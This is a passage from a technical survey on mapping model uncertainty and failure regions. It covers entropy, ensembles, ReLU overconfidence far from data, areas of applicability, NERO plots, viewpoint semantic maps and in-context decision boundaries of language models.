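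The variance also depends heavily on the kernel's length scale ℓ, which sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. With one noise-free training point at distance d and the kernel exp(−d²/2ℓ²), the variance is 1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²). At a distance of 0.5, the variance is 0.98 if ℓ is 0.25 and 0.22 if ℓ is 1. A variance map is hard to interpret unless its author states the length scale.

The fourth quantity is the distance to the nearest training input, the minimum of ‖x − x_i‖ over all training inputs x_i. In this plain form it doesn't involve the model. Like a gradient arrow, it depends on the units of the inputs.

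The toy classifier shows how far these measures can diverge. Its training data lie within radius 1.5 of the centre and, for simplicity, are assumed to fill that disc densely. Suppose a second ensemble member has the score 4(x1² + x2² − 1)(3 − x1² − x2²). It predicts the same class as the toy classifier everywhere within radius 1.5, but its score turns negative again beyond radius 1.73.

| Input | Entropy of the toy classifier | Average entropy of the two members | Disagreement | Distance to training data |
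|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 0.5 |

At (2, 0), where there are no data, the toy classifier's entropy is about a thousandth of its value at the centre. An entropy map would show a bright ring at radius 1 and darken steadily towards the edges, where data are missing. The ensemble's disagreement reveals the missing data only because the second member happens to behave differently there. If its score were 3(x1² + x2² − 1), both members would predict class 1 at (2, 0) with near certainty, and the disagreement would almost vanish.

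Random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees, also fail to show greater uncertainty outside the range of their training data. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, fitted one to data with a single input and plotted the spread of the trees' predictions. The spread stayed constant beyond the last training point, because each tree keeps returning the value it gives at the edge of the data.

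### Why networks become confident far from their data

The toy classifier's confidence outside its data might seem to be an accident of its formula. However, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a large family of neural networks behaves the same way. ReLU networks pass numbers through layers of weighted sums and replace negative results with zero. The proof has four steps:

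1. A ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many convex regions with flat sides. Within each region, every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant.
2. Multiplying an input x by a growing factor α moves it outwards in a straight line. The line can't leave a convex region and return to it, and there are finitely many regions, so the point eventually stays in one of them.
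3. In that final region, the score of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, with v_k and a_k fixed. The class with the largest v_k · x pulls ahead of the others at a constant rate.
4. The softmax function converts this growing gap into a probability that approaches 1.

If the gap between two classes grows by 0.5 per unit of α and the constants are equal, the confidence is 0.993 at α = 10 and 0.99995 at α = 20. The proof covers almost every direction, assuming that no two classes have identical vectors v_k in a region. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition for a normally trained network.

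Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, doesn't solve this problem. It divides all scores by a constant, so the gap grows more slowly but still without limit. The scores of networks built from radial basis functions instead fade far from the data, as the support vector machine's score does in Baehrens and colleagues' example, so every class gets nearly the same probability.

Image pixels have a limited range, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues therefore tested images of random noise, multiplying each by the smallest factor that produced 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits and 8.1 for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They then forced the pixel values back into the valid range. The digit classifier still assigned over 95% confidence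 to 98.7% of the images, and the CIFAR-10 classifier did so for 99.9%.

### What the remedies achieve

Hein and colleagues tried to prevent the problem by adding noise images to the training data and penalising any confidence in them. They searched around each noise image for the variant with the highest confidence and trained on that. On such worst-case noise, the CIFAR-10 classifier's average confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.11, close to the minimum of 0.10 for ten classes, and its test error didn't increase. On photographs of house numbers, average confidence fell from 0.80 to 0.26, but on CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs from other classes, it stayed at 0.76. The method therefore reduced confidence on images very unlike the training data, but not on plausible images of unfamiliar things. Scaling the noise could still produce 99.9% confidence, as the theorem implies, though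 the median scaling factor needed rose from 8.1 to 45.3.

*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2023) introduces PreLoad, a method that changes the network itself by adding a class for unfamiliar inputs. Ordinary class scores are weighted sums of the features in the network's last hidden layer, while the extra class's score is a positively weighted sum of the squares of those features. For example, with a single feature g, the ordinary score might be 3g and the extra score 0.1g². At g = 10, the ordinary score is higher, at 30 to 10, but at g = 100 the extra score is higher, at 1,000 to 300. The team proved that, for ReLU networks, the extra class eventually has the highest score as inputs move farther out in almost every direction.

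The test of PreLoad used a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar inputs and measured how many unfamiliar ones also passed. The far-away inputs were noise, scaled up or shifted by a factor of 10,000. Standard networks accepted at least 99% of these. PreLoad accepted none, as did a simpler method that fits a density model to the last-layer features of the training data. On realistic unfamiliar images, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the standard network accepted 51%, the density model 38% and PreLoad 6%. With CIFAR-100, the figures were 77%, 66% and 26%. PreLoad had trained on 300,000 unrelated images that the density model never received, so some of its advantage may come from the extra data. Rejecting every far-away input did not predict good results on unfamiliar inputs closer to the training data.

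Rashid and colleagues also point out that some architectures avoid the limit. Layer normalisation, a standard component of transformers, rescales the features of every input, so the scores computed from them stay bounded. Confidence then can't get arbitrarily close to 1, but it can still be high. If two scores differ by at most 10, for example, confidence can reach 0.99995.

### The area of applicability

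Environmental scientists have developed a way to show where a model lacks data. They typically train a model on field samples, such as soil measurements, then apply it to every grid square of a country or continent. In the resulting map, each point p is a place, and the function s gives the model inputs for that place, such as its temperature and rainfall. Every displayed input therefore belongs to a real place, but the training data may not include similar conditions. A mountain near a sampled valley can differ more from the training data than a distant valley with the same climate as the sampled one.

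Meyer and Pebesma measure this unfamiliarity in input space and draw the result on the geographic map. Their method has five steps:

1. Standardise each input using its mean and standard deviation in the training data, and multiply it by its importance in the fitted model.
2. For each place, find the distance to the nearest training point in this weighted space.
3. Divide that distance by the average distance between all pairs of training points. The result is the dissimilarity index, which is 0 for an exact match and above 1 for a place farther from its nearest training point than two typical training points are from each other.
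4. Compute the same index for every training point, using its nearest neighbour outside its own cross-validation fold. (Cross-validation divides the data into parts, called folds, and tests the model on each fold after training it on the others.)
5. Take the 95th percentile of those training values as a threshold. All places at or below it form the area of applicability.

The fourth step links the map to a measured error. Inputs inside the area are about as close to the training data as the held-out cases were in cross-validation, so the cross-validation error should apply there on average. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026) notes that an error estimate for a whole map may not hold in parts that differ completely from the training data, so showing where the estimate should apply adds information.

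Meyer and Pebesma chose the 95th percentile after running 972 simulations on maps of Europe with true values they had generated. With that threshold, the actual error inside the area differed from the cross-validation error by 0.002 on average. In one example, a random forest learned values ranging from 0 to 1 from 50 places. Its cross-validation error was 0.08, while its actual error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside. Across the map, the dissimilarity index correlated with the error at 0.71, or 0.62 without importance weights. The spread among the trees followed a different pattern from the errors.

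The area depends on how the cross-validation divides the data. The team also simulated 500 samples in clusters around 50 locations. With random folds, most held-out samples had close neighbours in the training data, and the cross-validation error was 0.021. Holding out whole clusters raised the error to 0.039 and produced a considerably larger area. The actual errors within the two areas were reasonably close to these estimates, at 0.024 for random folds and 0.043 for cluster-based folds. The map therefore has no single correct boundary, and readers need to know which error estimate it belongs to.

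Authors also use different thresholds. *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests* (2026), which applies the method to the Carpathian Mountains, replaces the 95th percentile with the largest training value after excluding outliers. The choice of scale also matters, because taking the logarithm of an input wouldn't affect a random forest's predictions but would change the distances and could move the edge of the area considerably.

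Another weakness is that one isolated sample can make everything around it look well supported. The software described in *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) also reports the local data point density, which is the number of training points within the threshold distance. Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025) developed this measure. In the simulations in *Estimation of local training data point densities*, predictions tended to be better where the density was higher, and the density appeared to add information beyond the distance to the nearest point.

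### Whether high uncertainty coincides with error

In Meyer and Pebesma's simulations, the true values depended entirely on the model's inputs, so missing data were the main source of error. They expected a weaker relationship between dissimilarity and error in harder problems. *Watching Trade from Space* (2026), which estimates trade through ports from satellite images, provides a test with real data. It repeatedly split a set of US ports in half at random, trained a model on one half and compared the dissimilarity index with the model's errors on the other. The rank correlation averaged 0.25 and was positive in 56 of 60 trials. Unfamiliar ports tended to have larger errors, but the index left most of the differences in error between ports unexplained.

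The study then applied the model to 35 Russian ports. None exceeded the greatest dissimilarity within the US training data, but 33 were in the farthest quarter of that range. If an auditor set the limit at that maximum, the map would mark all 35 as supported and hide that nearly all are close to the limit. Colouring the map by the index itself avoids this.

Some failures occur on inputs that don't look unusual. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, studied the driving systems LaneSegNet, which maps nearby lanes from camera images, and VAD, which plans the car's path. They fitted a density model to each system's internal features on training frames and scored new frames by how improbable their features were. They also trained small classifiers on labelled failures, using either the internal features or information available outside the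 model. For VAD, this outside information was the planned path, the driving command and the car's motion.

A lane map counted as a failure if its average geometric error exceeded half a metre. A plan failed if it strayed more than two metres on average from the human driver's path or caused a collision that the human had avoided. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

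| Basis for predicting failure | Lane maps | Planned paths |
|---|---|---|
| How unusual the internal features are | 0.636–0.729 | 0.500–0.526 |
| Classifier using internal features | 0.780 | 0.844 |
| Classifier using outside information | 0.825 | 0.900 |
| Classifier using both | 0.811 | 0.890 |

How unusual a frame's features were was moderately useful for finding poor lane maps but almost useless for finding bad plans. The planner failed on 31% of the 5,119 test frames, and the features of those frames were no more unusual than the rest. An uncertainty map based on these feature distances would not have marked the failures. The classifiers did much better because they were trained on labelled failures, and those with access to internal features did not clearly outperform those using only outside information. This helps auditors with only black-box access, provided they can obtain the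 labels.

The study also shows how a high score can mislead. One classifier predicted errors of more than 10 degrees in the planned heading with an area under the curve of 0.922. But the driving command alone reached 0.795, because such errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads. Among strongly curved paths, every monitor performed close to chance. A map coloured by such a monitor's predictions would highlight turns as a group without showing which turns go wrong, so an auditor also needs to measure performance within the highlighted region. The tests used recorded drives, in which the car never followed the planned path, so they don't directly measure safety on the road.

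A related question is whether confidence matches accuracy. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the predictions it makes with confidence 0.8 are correct. Expected calibration error groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b/n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b of the n predictions fall in group b. Rashid and colleagues measured it on rotated digits and on CIFAR-10 photographs with added corruption. As the corruption of the photographs increased, the standard network's calibration deteriorated more than that of any other method. A fine-tuned version of PreLoad did best on digits rotated by more than 30 degrees, but an older method that trains networks to give unrelated images equal class probabilities did best on the photographs. Good calibration under one kind of change therefore doesn't guarantee it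 under another.

Perfect overall calibration can hide a failure region. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 50 in each of two regions. If it gets all 50 right in the first region and 30 right in the second, its overall accuracy is 80% and its calibration error is zero, but its confidence in the second region is 20 percentage points too high.

### Missing and conflicting evidence in a single image

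Evidential networks aim to separate a lack of evidence from conflicting evidence with one model and one run. For each of K classes, such a network outputs an amount of evidence e_k that can't be negative. Jeong, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty*, convert these amounts as follows:

S = Σ (e_k + 1), b_k = e_k/S, u = K/S.

Here b_k is the belief in class k, and u, the vacuity, represents missing evidence. The beliefs and the vacuity sum to 1. If a two-class network outputs no evidence, the vacuity is 1. If it outputs 9 units for each class, each belief is 0.45 and the vacuity is 0.1. In both cases each class has a probability of 0.5, so the entropy is the same. Another measure, dissonance, represents conflicting evidence. When only two classes have any belief, it equals twice the smaller belief, which is 0 in the first case and 0.9 in the second.

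The main objection is that "evidence" here is another network output, not a measurement of how much training data lies near the input. Hein and colleagues' argument suggests how this can fail. Far from the data, a ReLU network's outputs change linearly with distance. If any output increases, the evidence grows without limit and the vacuity falls towards zero, when it should be high.

Jeong and colleagues counter this by training on artificial unfamiliar images, including noise and random rotations. They tested one model by rotating a handwritten nine through 180 degrees, a change similar to those in its training. Vacuity was high throughout, even at the start, when the model still classified the digit correctly, so in this test it didn't separate right answers from wrong ones. They also gave a photograph of the Statue of Liberty and a parachutist to a model with no class for statues. Vacuity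 was only 0.21. Most of the belief went to "parachute" (0.47) and "church" (0.33), so the unfamiliar object showed up as conflict, with a dissonance of 0.65.

The team's main contribution is the Uncertainty Activation Map, which distributes these quantities over the pixels of one image. It uses FullGrad, a method that relies on gradients to show how strongly each part of an image contributes to a class score. The vacuity assigned to a pixel q is

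u(q) = 1 − Σ b_k A_k(q),

where A_k(q) is the pixel's contribution to class k, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A second map highlights pixels that contribute to two or more classes with substantial belief. For the statue photograph, the maps for single classes linked "parachute" to the parachutist and "church" to the statue. A reviewer can see from this that the two answers come from different objects, and may suspect that a class is missing. An uncertainty map over input space would give the whole photograph a single colour and couldn't show this.

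The beliefs b_k come from the whole image, however, and the heatmap only spreads them over the pixels, so it doesn't measure uncertainty separately for each part. Jeong and colleagues give the example of a dog whose face alone might produce a belief of 0.9 and whose partly hidden body might produce 0.3. Their map can't recover those values, because that would require running the model on each part separately, or 50 times for an image divided into 50 parts.

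They checked the maps by removing pixels and recording how far the relevant quantity fell. On CIFAR-10, removing the pixels with the highest dissonance first scored 0.41, against 0.33 for removing the lowest first, so the ranking was only slightly informative. On handwritten digits, only five images had any dissonance to test. Like any heatmap, these maps also do not show whether other photographs of statues cause the same conflict.

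### Confident, well supplied with data and wrong

None of the measures described here detects a region where the training labels are consistently wrong. Suppose all training inputs within 0.2 of (0.3, 0) are labelled class 0, as the toy classifier predicts, but their true class is 1. If the training data are spread evenly, this patch contains 1.8% of them. The classifier's confidence there lies between 0.95 and 0.98, so the entropy is low. Other ensemble members trained on the same labels would learn the same mistake and agree. Many training inputs are nearby, so the Gaussian-process variance is small and the distance to the nearest training input is practically zero.

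The same can happen when the labels were right during training but the correct answer has since changed. New cases then fall among old training inputs, and every map shows them as well supported. A test set doesn't help if its labels come from the same source as the training labels, because the wrong predictions will match them. Only current cases with independently established labels would expose the region.

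## Maps over a few meaningful parameters

Nobody knows the right answer for most inputs on an uncertainty map, but an auditor who generates the inputs can know it. Someone who renders an image from a 3D model of a chair knows that it shows a chair, so a map over camera angles can show directly where a classifier is wrong. The axes of such a map also have a physical meaning. If a network fails on a chair seen from 40 degrees above, an engineer can check this with a real camera, but can do little with a failure along an arbitrary direction through 150,000 pixel values.

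### Network semantic maps

Hamdi and Ghanem (2019), in *Towards Analyzing Semantic Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, drew such pictures for image classifiers and called them network semantic maps. Each map shows the function

f(u) = C_z(R(S_z, u)),

where S_z is a 3D shape of class z, u is a pair of camera angles, R is a renderer that turns the shape and the angles into an image, and C_z is the probability the network assigns to the correct class z. The renderer plays the part of the function s.

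One angle was the azimuth, which takes the camera 360 degrees around the object. The other was the elevation, from 10 degrees below the horizontal to straight overhead. A grid with steps of 3 degrees has 120 by about 33 points, so each map took about 4,000 evaluations. The team mapped 100 shapes from 10 classes for each of four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. This took 1.6 million evaluations in total.

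The maps had sharp drops. When the camera moved slightly around a teapot, the score of the network InceptionV3 fell from 100% to almost zero, although people in the lab recognised the teapot from every angle. On the two-dimensional maps, some of these drops formed what Hamdi and Ghanem call "semantic traps", pockets of failure inside regions where the network was very confident. These traps were most visible in InceptionV3's maps of complex shapes such as chairs.

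Spot checks can easily miss a trap. A trap 9 degrees wide and 9 degrees high contains about 9 of the 4,000 grid points, so 50 randomly chosen views would miss it 89% of the time. The grid can also miss a trap narrower than 3 degrees, which can fall between its points.

To find out whether the failures come from the networks or from their training data, Hamdi and Ghanem averaged the maps of several networks and of ten shapes per class. Some holes remained, and they concluded that ImageNet probably contains few photographs from those angles. They inferred this from the maps without counting the photographs, and other explanations are possible. Rendered objects differ from photographed ones in ways that could affect all four networks, and some views may contain too little information, such as a cup seen from straight above, which looks like little more than a circle.

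### Comparing networks by robust volume

The team also condensed the maps into one number per network, the robust volume. From a starting point on the map, an algorithm grows a box of camera angles within which the network keeps recognising the object. The robust volume is the average size of these boxes as a share of the whole map, taken over 100 shapes, four fixed starting points and three versions of the algorithm. The table compares each network's robust volume with the share of ImageNet photographs for which its first guess was wrong.

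| Network | Robust volume | Error on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 8.87% | 43.45% |
| VGG-11 | 9.72% | 30.98% |
| ResNet50 | 16.79% | 23.85% |
| InceptionV3 | 7.92% | 22.55% |

InceptionV3 made the fewest errors on photographs but had the smallest robust volume, less than half that of ResNet50. Hamdi and Ghanem conclude that accuracy and semantic robustness are separate properties.

However, the way they chose the shapes may favour ResNet50. They kept a shape only if its average ResNet score over the map reached 0.1, which removed the shapes that ResNet handled worst but not those that the other networks handled worst. Suppose two equally good networks each recognise half of the candidate shapes over 20% of the map and the other half nowhere, independently of each other. If only the shapes that the first network recognises are kept, it gets a robust volume of 20% and the second gets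 10%. Real networks tend to recognise the same shapes, so the actual bias is probably smaller, but we can't tell from the published figures how much of ResNet50's lead it explains. An auditor could avoid the problem by including every shape that at least one network recognises, or by repeating the comparison with each network as the filter.

The broader conclusion doesn't depend on ResNet50. AlexNet had no such advantage, and its robust volume was slightly larger than InceptionV3's even though its error was almost twice as high. But the difference in volume is only one percentage point, and the table gives no margin of error.

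### Growing a region instead of filling a grid

A full grid is practical only for very few parameters. Hamdi and Ghanem used 180 values to plot the teapot's scores around a full circle. With eight parameters, including the angles, lighting and distance, the same resolution would take 180^8 = 1.1 × 10^18 evaluations, or about 35 million years at a thousand evaluations per second.

Their alternative looks only at the neighbourhood of a chosen point:

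1. Start with a tiny box around the point u0. With n parameters, the box has 2^n corners.
2. Run the network at every corner.
3. Use the corner scores to estimate how moving each side would change the total score inside the box, and move the sides accordingly.
4. Repeat, in their experiments 800 times.

With one parameter, the box is an interval from a to b. In the simplest version, its right end moves by

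η · (f(b) − λ(b − a)),

where η sets the step size and λ sets a penalty on the width. A high score at b pushes the end outwards and the penalty pulls it back. Without the penalty the interval would never stop growing, because the score is always positive. But the penalty also means that no interval can grow wider than 1/λ, however well the network performs, and this version usually found smaller regions than the others.

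Two improved versions look for a box with high scores inside and low scores in a thin shell around it, so the sides tend to settle where the score drops. One needs only black-box access but must also evaluate the corners of the shell. The other avoids those extra evaluations by using gradients at the corners of the box. Both tended to reach the same bounds from different starting points within one region.

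The table compares the cost of a grid with that of the simplest version. The black-box version with a shell costs twice as much.

| Parameters | Full grid, 180 values each | Corners per step | Evaluations in 800 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32,400 | 4 | 3,200 |
| 8 | 1.1 × 10^18 | 256 | 204,800 |
| 20 | 1.3 × 10^45 | 1,048,576 | 839 million |

Region growing makes eight parameters feasible, but each additional parameter still doubles the number of evaluations. With only two parameters it offers little advantage, since it needs 3,200 evaluations for one starting point and Hamdi and Ghanem produced an entire map with 4,000.

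These savings are possible because the method never evaluates the classifier inside the box. Suppose a box for class 1 in the toy classifier starts at (0, 2) and grows equally on all sides. Its lower corners pass on either side of the circle, and the probability of class 1 at these corners never falls below 0.98, its value at (−1, 1) and (1, 1). Once every side has moved by 3, the box contains the whole circle, where the classifier predicts class 0. A supposedly robust region can therefore contain the kind of trap that the maps revealed. Evaluating some random points inside the finished box would help guard against this and take little computation.

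The same algorithm can find failure regions if it uses 1 − f instead of f. It then has to start from a known failure, so it can measure how far that failure region extends but can't search the rest of the space for others.

### Views that are ambiguous for any model

Some holes in a semantic map come from the view rather than the model. A painting seen exactly edge-on looks like a thin line, so no classifier could tell it from a shelf. Vision researchers call this an accidental view, where the camera's position hides the object's structure. Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024) tried to separate such views from those that are merely rare in the training data in *Not all Views are Created Equal*.

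They measured the instability of a view v by comparing it with its neighbours:

instability(v) = the average of d(F(v), F(w)) over nearby views w.

F(v) is the list of features a model computes from the image, and d is the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two such lists. The measure resembles the length of a gradient arrow, with camera position as the input and the model's internal features as the output. The team applied it to nine vision models. One of their two collections contained 8,200 household products, each rendered from 72 directions. They took the most unstable 3% of views and used a clustering algorithm to divide them into accidental and rare views. On average, this division matched a human annotator's labels for 78% of the views.

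They then tested CLIP, a model that matches images with text, without further training. On the rendered products, the right category was among its top five predictions for 69% of stable views, 43% of rare ones and 3% of accidental ones. On frames from real videos of everyday objects, its top prediction was right for 79%, 68% and 48%, respectively.

The views that were rare largely differed across the nine models. The overlap between two models' sets, measured as the number of views in both sets divided by the number in at least one, averaged 0.12 for rare views and 0.52 for accidental views. This complicates Hamdi and Ghanem's suggestion that the holes their networks had in common come from shared training data. Those holes could also be views from which the object is hard to recognise at all. The simplest way to decide is to show the rendered images to people, because if they can name the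 object, the failure is the model's.

### Viewpoint tests of newer models

The networks in these maps are old, but newer vision-language models are also sensitive to viewpoint. *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations* (2025) introduces a benchmark that varies an object's position, size, orientation and surroundings, and finds that the models' internal representations don't stay stable under these changes. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) tests whether models can judge how far a task has advanced by comparing an image with a demonstration. Most models did substantially worse when the image and demonstration came from different camera positions, with small and medium-sized models losing the most. Prompting models to reason about progress hardly helped the weaker ones. It modestly improved strong models such as GPT-5 when the camera positions differed, but often made them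 worse when the positions matched.

Comparing two conditions shows that a weakness exists but not where it is. To find which camera angles cause the problem, an auditor would still have to vary the angle step by step and plot the result.

Training can make a model less sensitive to camera viewpoint. *View Invariant Learning for Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments* (2025) studies agents that follow directions in everyday language through simulated buildings. Its training method improved their performance when the camera's height and angle varied. The resulting agent also did slightly better with a camera 0.8 metres above the ground than an earlier method designed for that viewpoint, despite having no training specific to that viewpoint. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) still describes robustness to camera rotation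 as comparatively little explored in segmentation, the task of outlining objects in an image.

### Scenario parameters in simulated driving

A driving simulator allows the same kind of map for a whole traffic situation instead of an object. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road ahead of the car. One axis is the car's speed, the other is the distance to the pedestrian, and the colour shows whether the simulated car hits them. Unlike the recorded drives that Advani and colleagues used, a simulator lets the car follow the path the system plans, so the map shows the consequences of the system's decisions.

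Some collisions on such a map are unavoidable, much like accidental views. If the car brakes at 8 metres per second squared after a delay of half a second, it needs

0.5v + v²/16 metres

to stop from a speed of v metres per second. This is 11 metres at a speed of 10, and 22 metres at a speed of 15. A collision at speed 15 and distance 15 therefore says little about the driving software, because braking alone could not have prevented it. A collision at speed 10 and distance 30 points to a fault in detecting the pedestrian or planning the response. Drawing the stopping curve on the map separates the two kinds, and a pocket of collisions on the safe side of the curve is a failure region worth investigating.

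A driving simulator adds two complications that a rendered teapot doesn't have. If other traffic moves randomly, the same speed and distance can lead to different outcomes, so every point needs several runs and the colour has to show a collision rate. The simulator's images and physics are also imperfect, so they may be the cause of a collision. Repeating some of the failing scenarios on a test track would help to check this.

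### NERO plots

Many auditors have real inputs but no 3D models from which to render new ones. They can still transform the inputs they have. Zhao, Matsuzawa and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Machine Learning Models with NERO*, apply every rotation or shift in a chosen set to an input and plot the model's error for each. (The name stands for Non-Equivariance Revealed on Orbits, and an orbit is the set of all transformed versions of one input.) For a transformation g, an input x with correct answer y and a model h, the plot shows

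loss(h(g·x), g·y).

A NERO plot compares the model's output on each transformed input with the correct answer, transformed to match. The correct answer may stay the same, as when someone rotates a photograph of a cat, or it may change predictably. If a pedestrian moves 5 pixels to the right in an image, the box a detector draws around them should move with them. A model whose output always changes as the correct answer does is equivariant. If its original prediction is also correct, its NERO plot is zero everywhere.

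The team's introductory example is a polar plot of a network's confidence in the correct digit as a handwritten digit is rotated. The direction from the centre gives the rotation angle, and the distance gives the confidence. A network trained only on upright digits was confident for small rotations and failed for large ones. A network trained on rotated digits produced an almost perfect circle for a four. An average over 50 images of the digit one had two lobes, at 0 and 180 degrees, because a one looks much the same upside down.

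The method assumes that rotating a digit never changes its correct label, which is doubtful for sixes and nines. The first network called a six a nine after a rotation of 170 degrees. This appears as an error in the plot, though many people would give the same answer. The second network still assigned moderate confidence to "six", perhaps because the nines in this collection tend to have a straighter side. An auditor has to decide whether a transformation changes the correct answer before treating a dip in the plot as a fault.

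For object detection, the team shifted objects by up to 64 pixels in each direction within a square window of 128 pixels. They mapped the results with the horizontal and vertical shift as axes and the overlap between the predicted and true boxes as colour. A detector trained only on centred objects performed well in a small spot in the middle. One trained with random shifts did well almost everywhere, but for one image it had dark patches at the edge of the map. The map located this failure, but the team had to inspect the individual outputs to find the cause. The detector had proposed three boxes at those shifts, as it did at neighbouring ones, and one of them overlapped well with the object, but it had ranked a worse box first.

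Rotations in three dimensions have too many degrees of freedom for a single flat plot. The plots for a classifier of 3D point clouds therefore showed only rotations about axes that lie in one of three planes. The plot for a bathtub was bright along a single stripe, because a network trained without rotations recognised the tub only when it turned about its vertical axis. These plots would not show a failure that occurs only for axes outside the three planes.

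### Consensus in place of correct answers

When no one has labelled the data, Zhao, Matsuzawa and colleagues replace the correct answer with what they call consensus:

consensus(x) = the average over all g of g⁻¹·h(g·x).

The model makes a prediction for each transformed input, the inverse transformation g⁻¹ moves that prediction back, and the results are averaged into a consensus. Suppose the left edge of an object is at pixel 40. After shifts of 0, 10 and 20 pixels, a detector places the edge at 40, 50 and 90. Moving these back gives 40, 40 and 70, with an average of 50. Because this consensus is inaccurate, the two correct predictions appear to be off by 10 pixels, and the wrong one by 20 instead of 30. The plot still shows the largest error at the 20-pixel shift.

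If the detector instead places the edge at 45, 55 and 65, all three predictions move back to 45. The plot shows no error, although every prediction is wrong by 5 pixels. Consensus measures whether a model's predictions agree with each other, so it can't reveal a mistake the model makes under every transformation. In the one example the team displayed, the plot based on consensus looked very similar to the one based on correct answers. They note that they haven't measured how reliable consensus is and that the method may assume a model that basically works.

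### When the prediction is itself a vector field

NERO plots also work for models that predict vector fields. In particle image velocimetry, physicists add small particles to a fluid, film them and estimate the velocity at every point from two successive images. The resulting vector field shows how the fluid moves and is not a gradient field.

Rotating the images by 90 degrees should change both the position and direction of the arrows in a correct prediction. For example, an arrow (1, 0) at position (3, 0) should become (0, 1) at position (0, 3). Swapping the two images, as if time ran backwards, should reverse every arrow. The team combined the eight rotations and reflections of a square with this reversal, which gives 16 versions of each image pair.

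One study compared a neural network, trained on 8,794 image pairs from six types of flow, with a conventional algorithm that needs no training. The simplest plot has 16 squares, each coloured by the average error for one transformed version of the image pairs. A more detailed plot replaces each square with a small map of the error across the fluid, so readers can see which orientations produce large errors and where in the flow they occur. On the 120 test pairs, the conventional algorithm was consistently better and almost perfectly equivariant. The network's errors varied with orientation, which is a defect in a measuring instrument because the motion of the fluid doesn't depend on how the camera is turned.

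A physicist who tried the tool said that average error is not informative enough, because the difficult part of a turbulent flow is often small. The team's evidence that the tool is useful in practice is anecdotal, since it consists of comments like this from two researchers at their own institution.

### Decision boundaries inside a language model's prompt

A language model doesn't take a small set of numbers as input, but an auditor can give it a task that varies by only a few numbers. One way is to use in-context learning, in which the model labels a new case using labelled examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. In *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024) wrote prompts with pairs of numbers, each labelled "Foo" or "Bar", followed by an unlabelled pair. They kept the examples fixed and moved the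 unlabelled pair across a 50 by 50 grid, so each map took 2,500 queries.

All six models in the main comparison, including GPT-4o, produced maps with surprisingly fragmented regions, even when a straight line separated the two classes and the prompt contained 128 examples. Accuracy on 100 test points rose with the number of examples, and for two of the models it rose about as fast as for conventional classifiers, but the boundaries stayed irregular. Judged by test score alone, these models would have seemed to have learned the rule, but the maps showed that small changes in the input numbers could flip the answer.

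Each of these maps describes a model together with one prompt. Shuffling the prompt's 32 examples or renaming the labels changed the boundary. An auditor who generalises from one map may therefore mistake an effect of the prompt for a property of the model. Storing the model's weights with 4 bits instead of 8 flipped answers mainly where the two labels had been about equally probable.

The team also smoothed the boundaries by training a model on many artificial classification tasks. Training on straight-line tasks alone carried over to curved boundaries and to three or four classes. In another method, the team used the uncertainty map to choose new examples for the prompt, adding some of the grid points with the highest entropy along with their correct labels. This gave smoother boundaries and higher accuracy than adding the same number of random examples.

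In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) mapped a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, on 20 two-feature tasks with 60 examples each. Its maps looked much more orderly than those of the older models. They matched the maps of a Gaussian process at 91.6% of the grid points, and those of a rule that copies the label of the nearest example at 91.0%. Most disagreements with the Gaussian process were near boundaries or in ambiguous areas.

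The two studies aren't directly comparable. Garnelo and Czarnecki used a coarser grid of 20 by 20 points, asked for many labels per query and displayed the majority answer from repeated runs, which removes much of the random variation. If a model gives one label 70% of the time, a single answer differs from its usual one in 30% of cases, but the majority of nine independent answers differs in 10%. A smooth map made this way shows the model's most common answers, and a user who asks once may get a different one.

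An auditor could not have replaced the maps by asking the model for its rule. Garnelo and Czarnecki asked the model to explain its rule for each of the 20 tasks and drew the boundary that each explanation implied. In 14 tasks, the stated rule didn't match the structure of the data, though in four of those the model's predictions largely matched it.

Their main result limits what any two-feature map can establish about such a model. They took two-dimensional tasks and rewrote each point as 4 to 64 numbers, each a weighted sum of the original two. The points still lay on a flat plane, and conventional classifiers did as well as before or better, but Claude's performance deteriorated rapidly. On real data sets, it was the only one of nine methods whose accuracy fell as the number of columns grew, and with about 16 or more columns it usually did no better than always guessing the most common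 class. The researchers also develop specialised models for tables, so they have an interest in this conclusion. They tested Claude without tools, and a model that can run code could fit a conventional classifier instead. *Decision Potential Surface* (2025) adds that boundary maps of this kind cover artificial classification tasks, not the open-ended text that language models normally produce.

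## Flat slices and averaged plots of a many-input model

Most models have far more than two inputs, and few come with a renderer that reduces them to a pair of meaningful settings. An auditor can still cut a flat plane through the input space:

s(a, b) = x0 + a·u + b·v.

Here x0 is the starting input, u and v are the two directions, and (a, b) is a point in the picture. If u and v are perpendicular and equally long, distances in the picture are proportional to distances in input space. Otherwise the picture is stretched or skewed.

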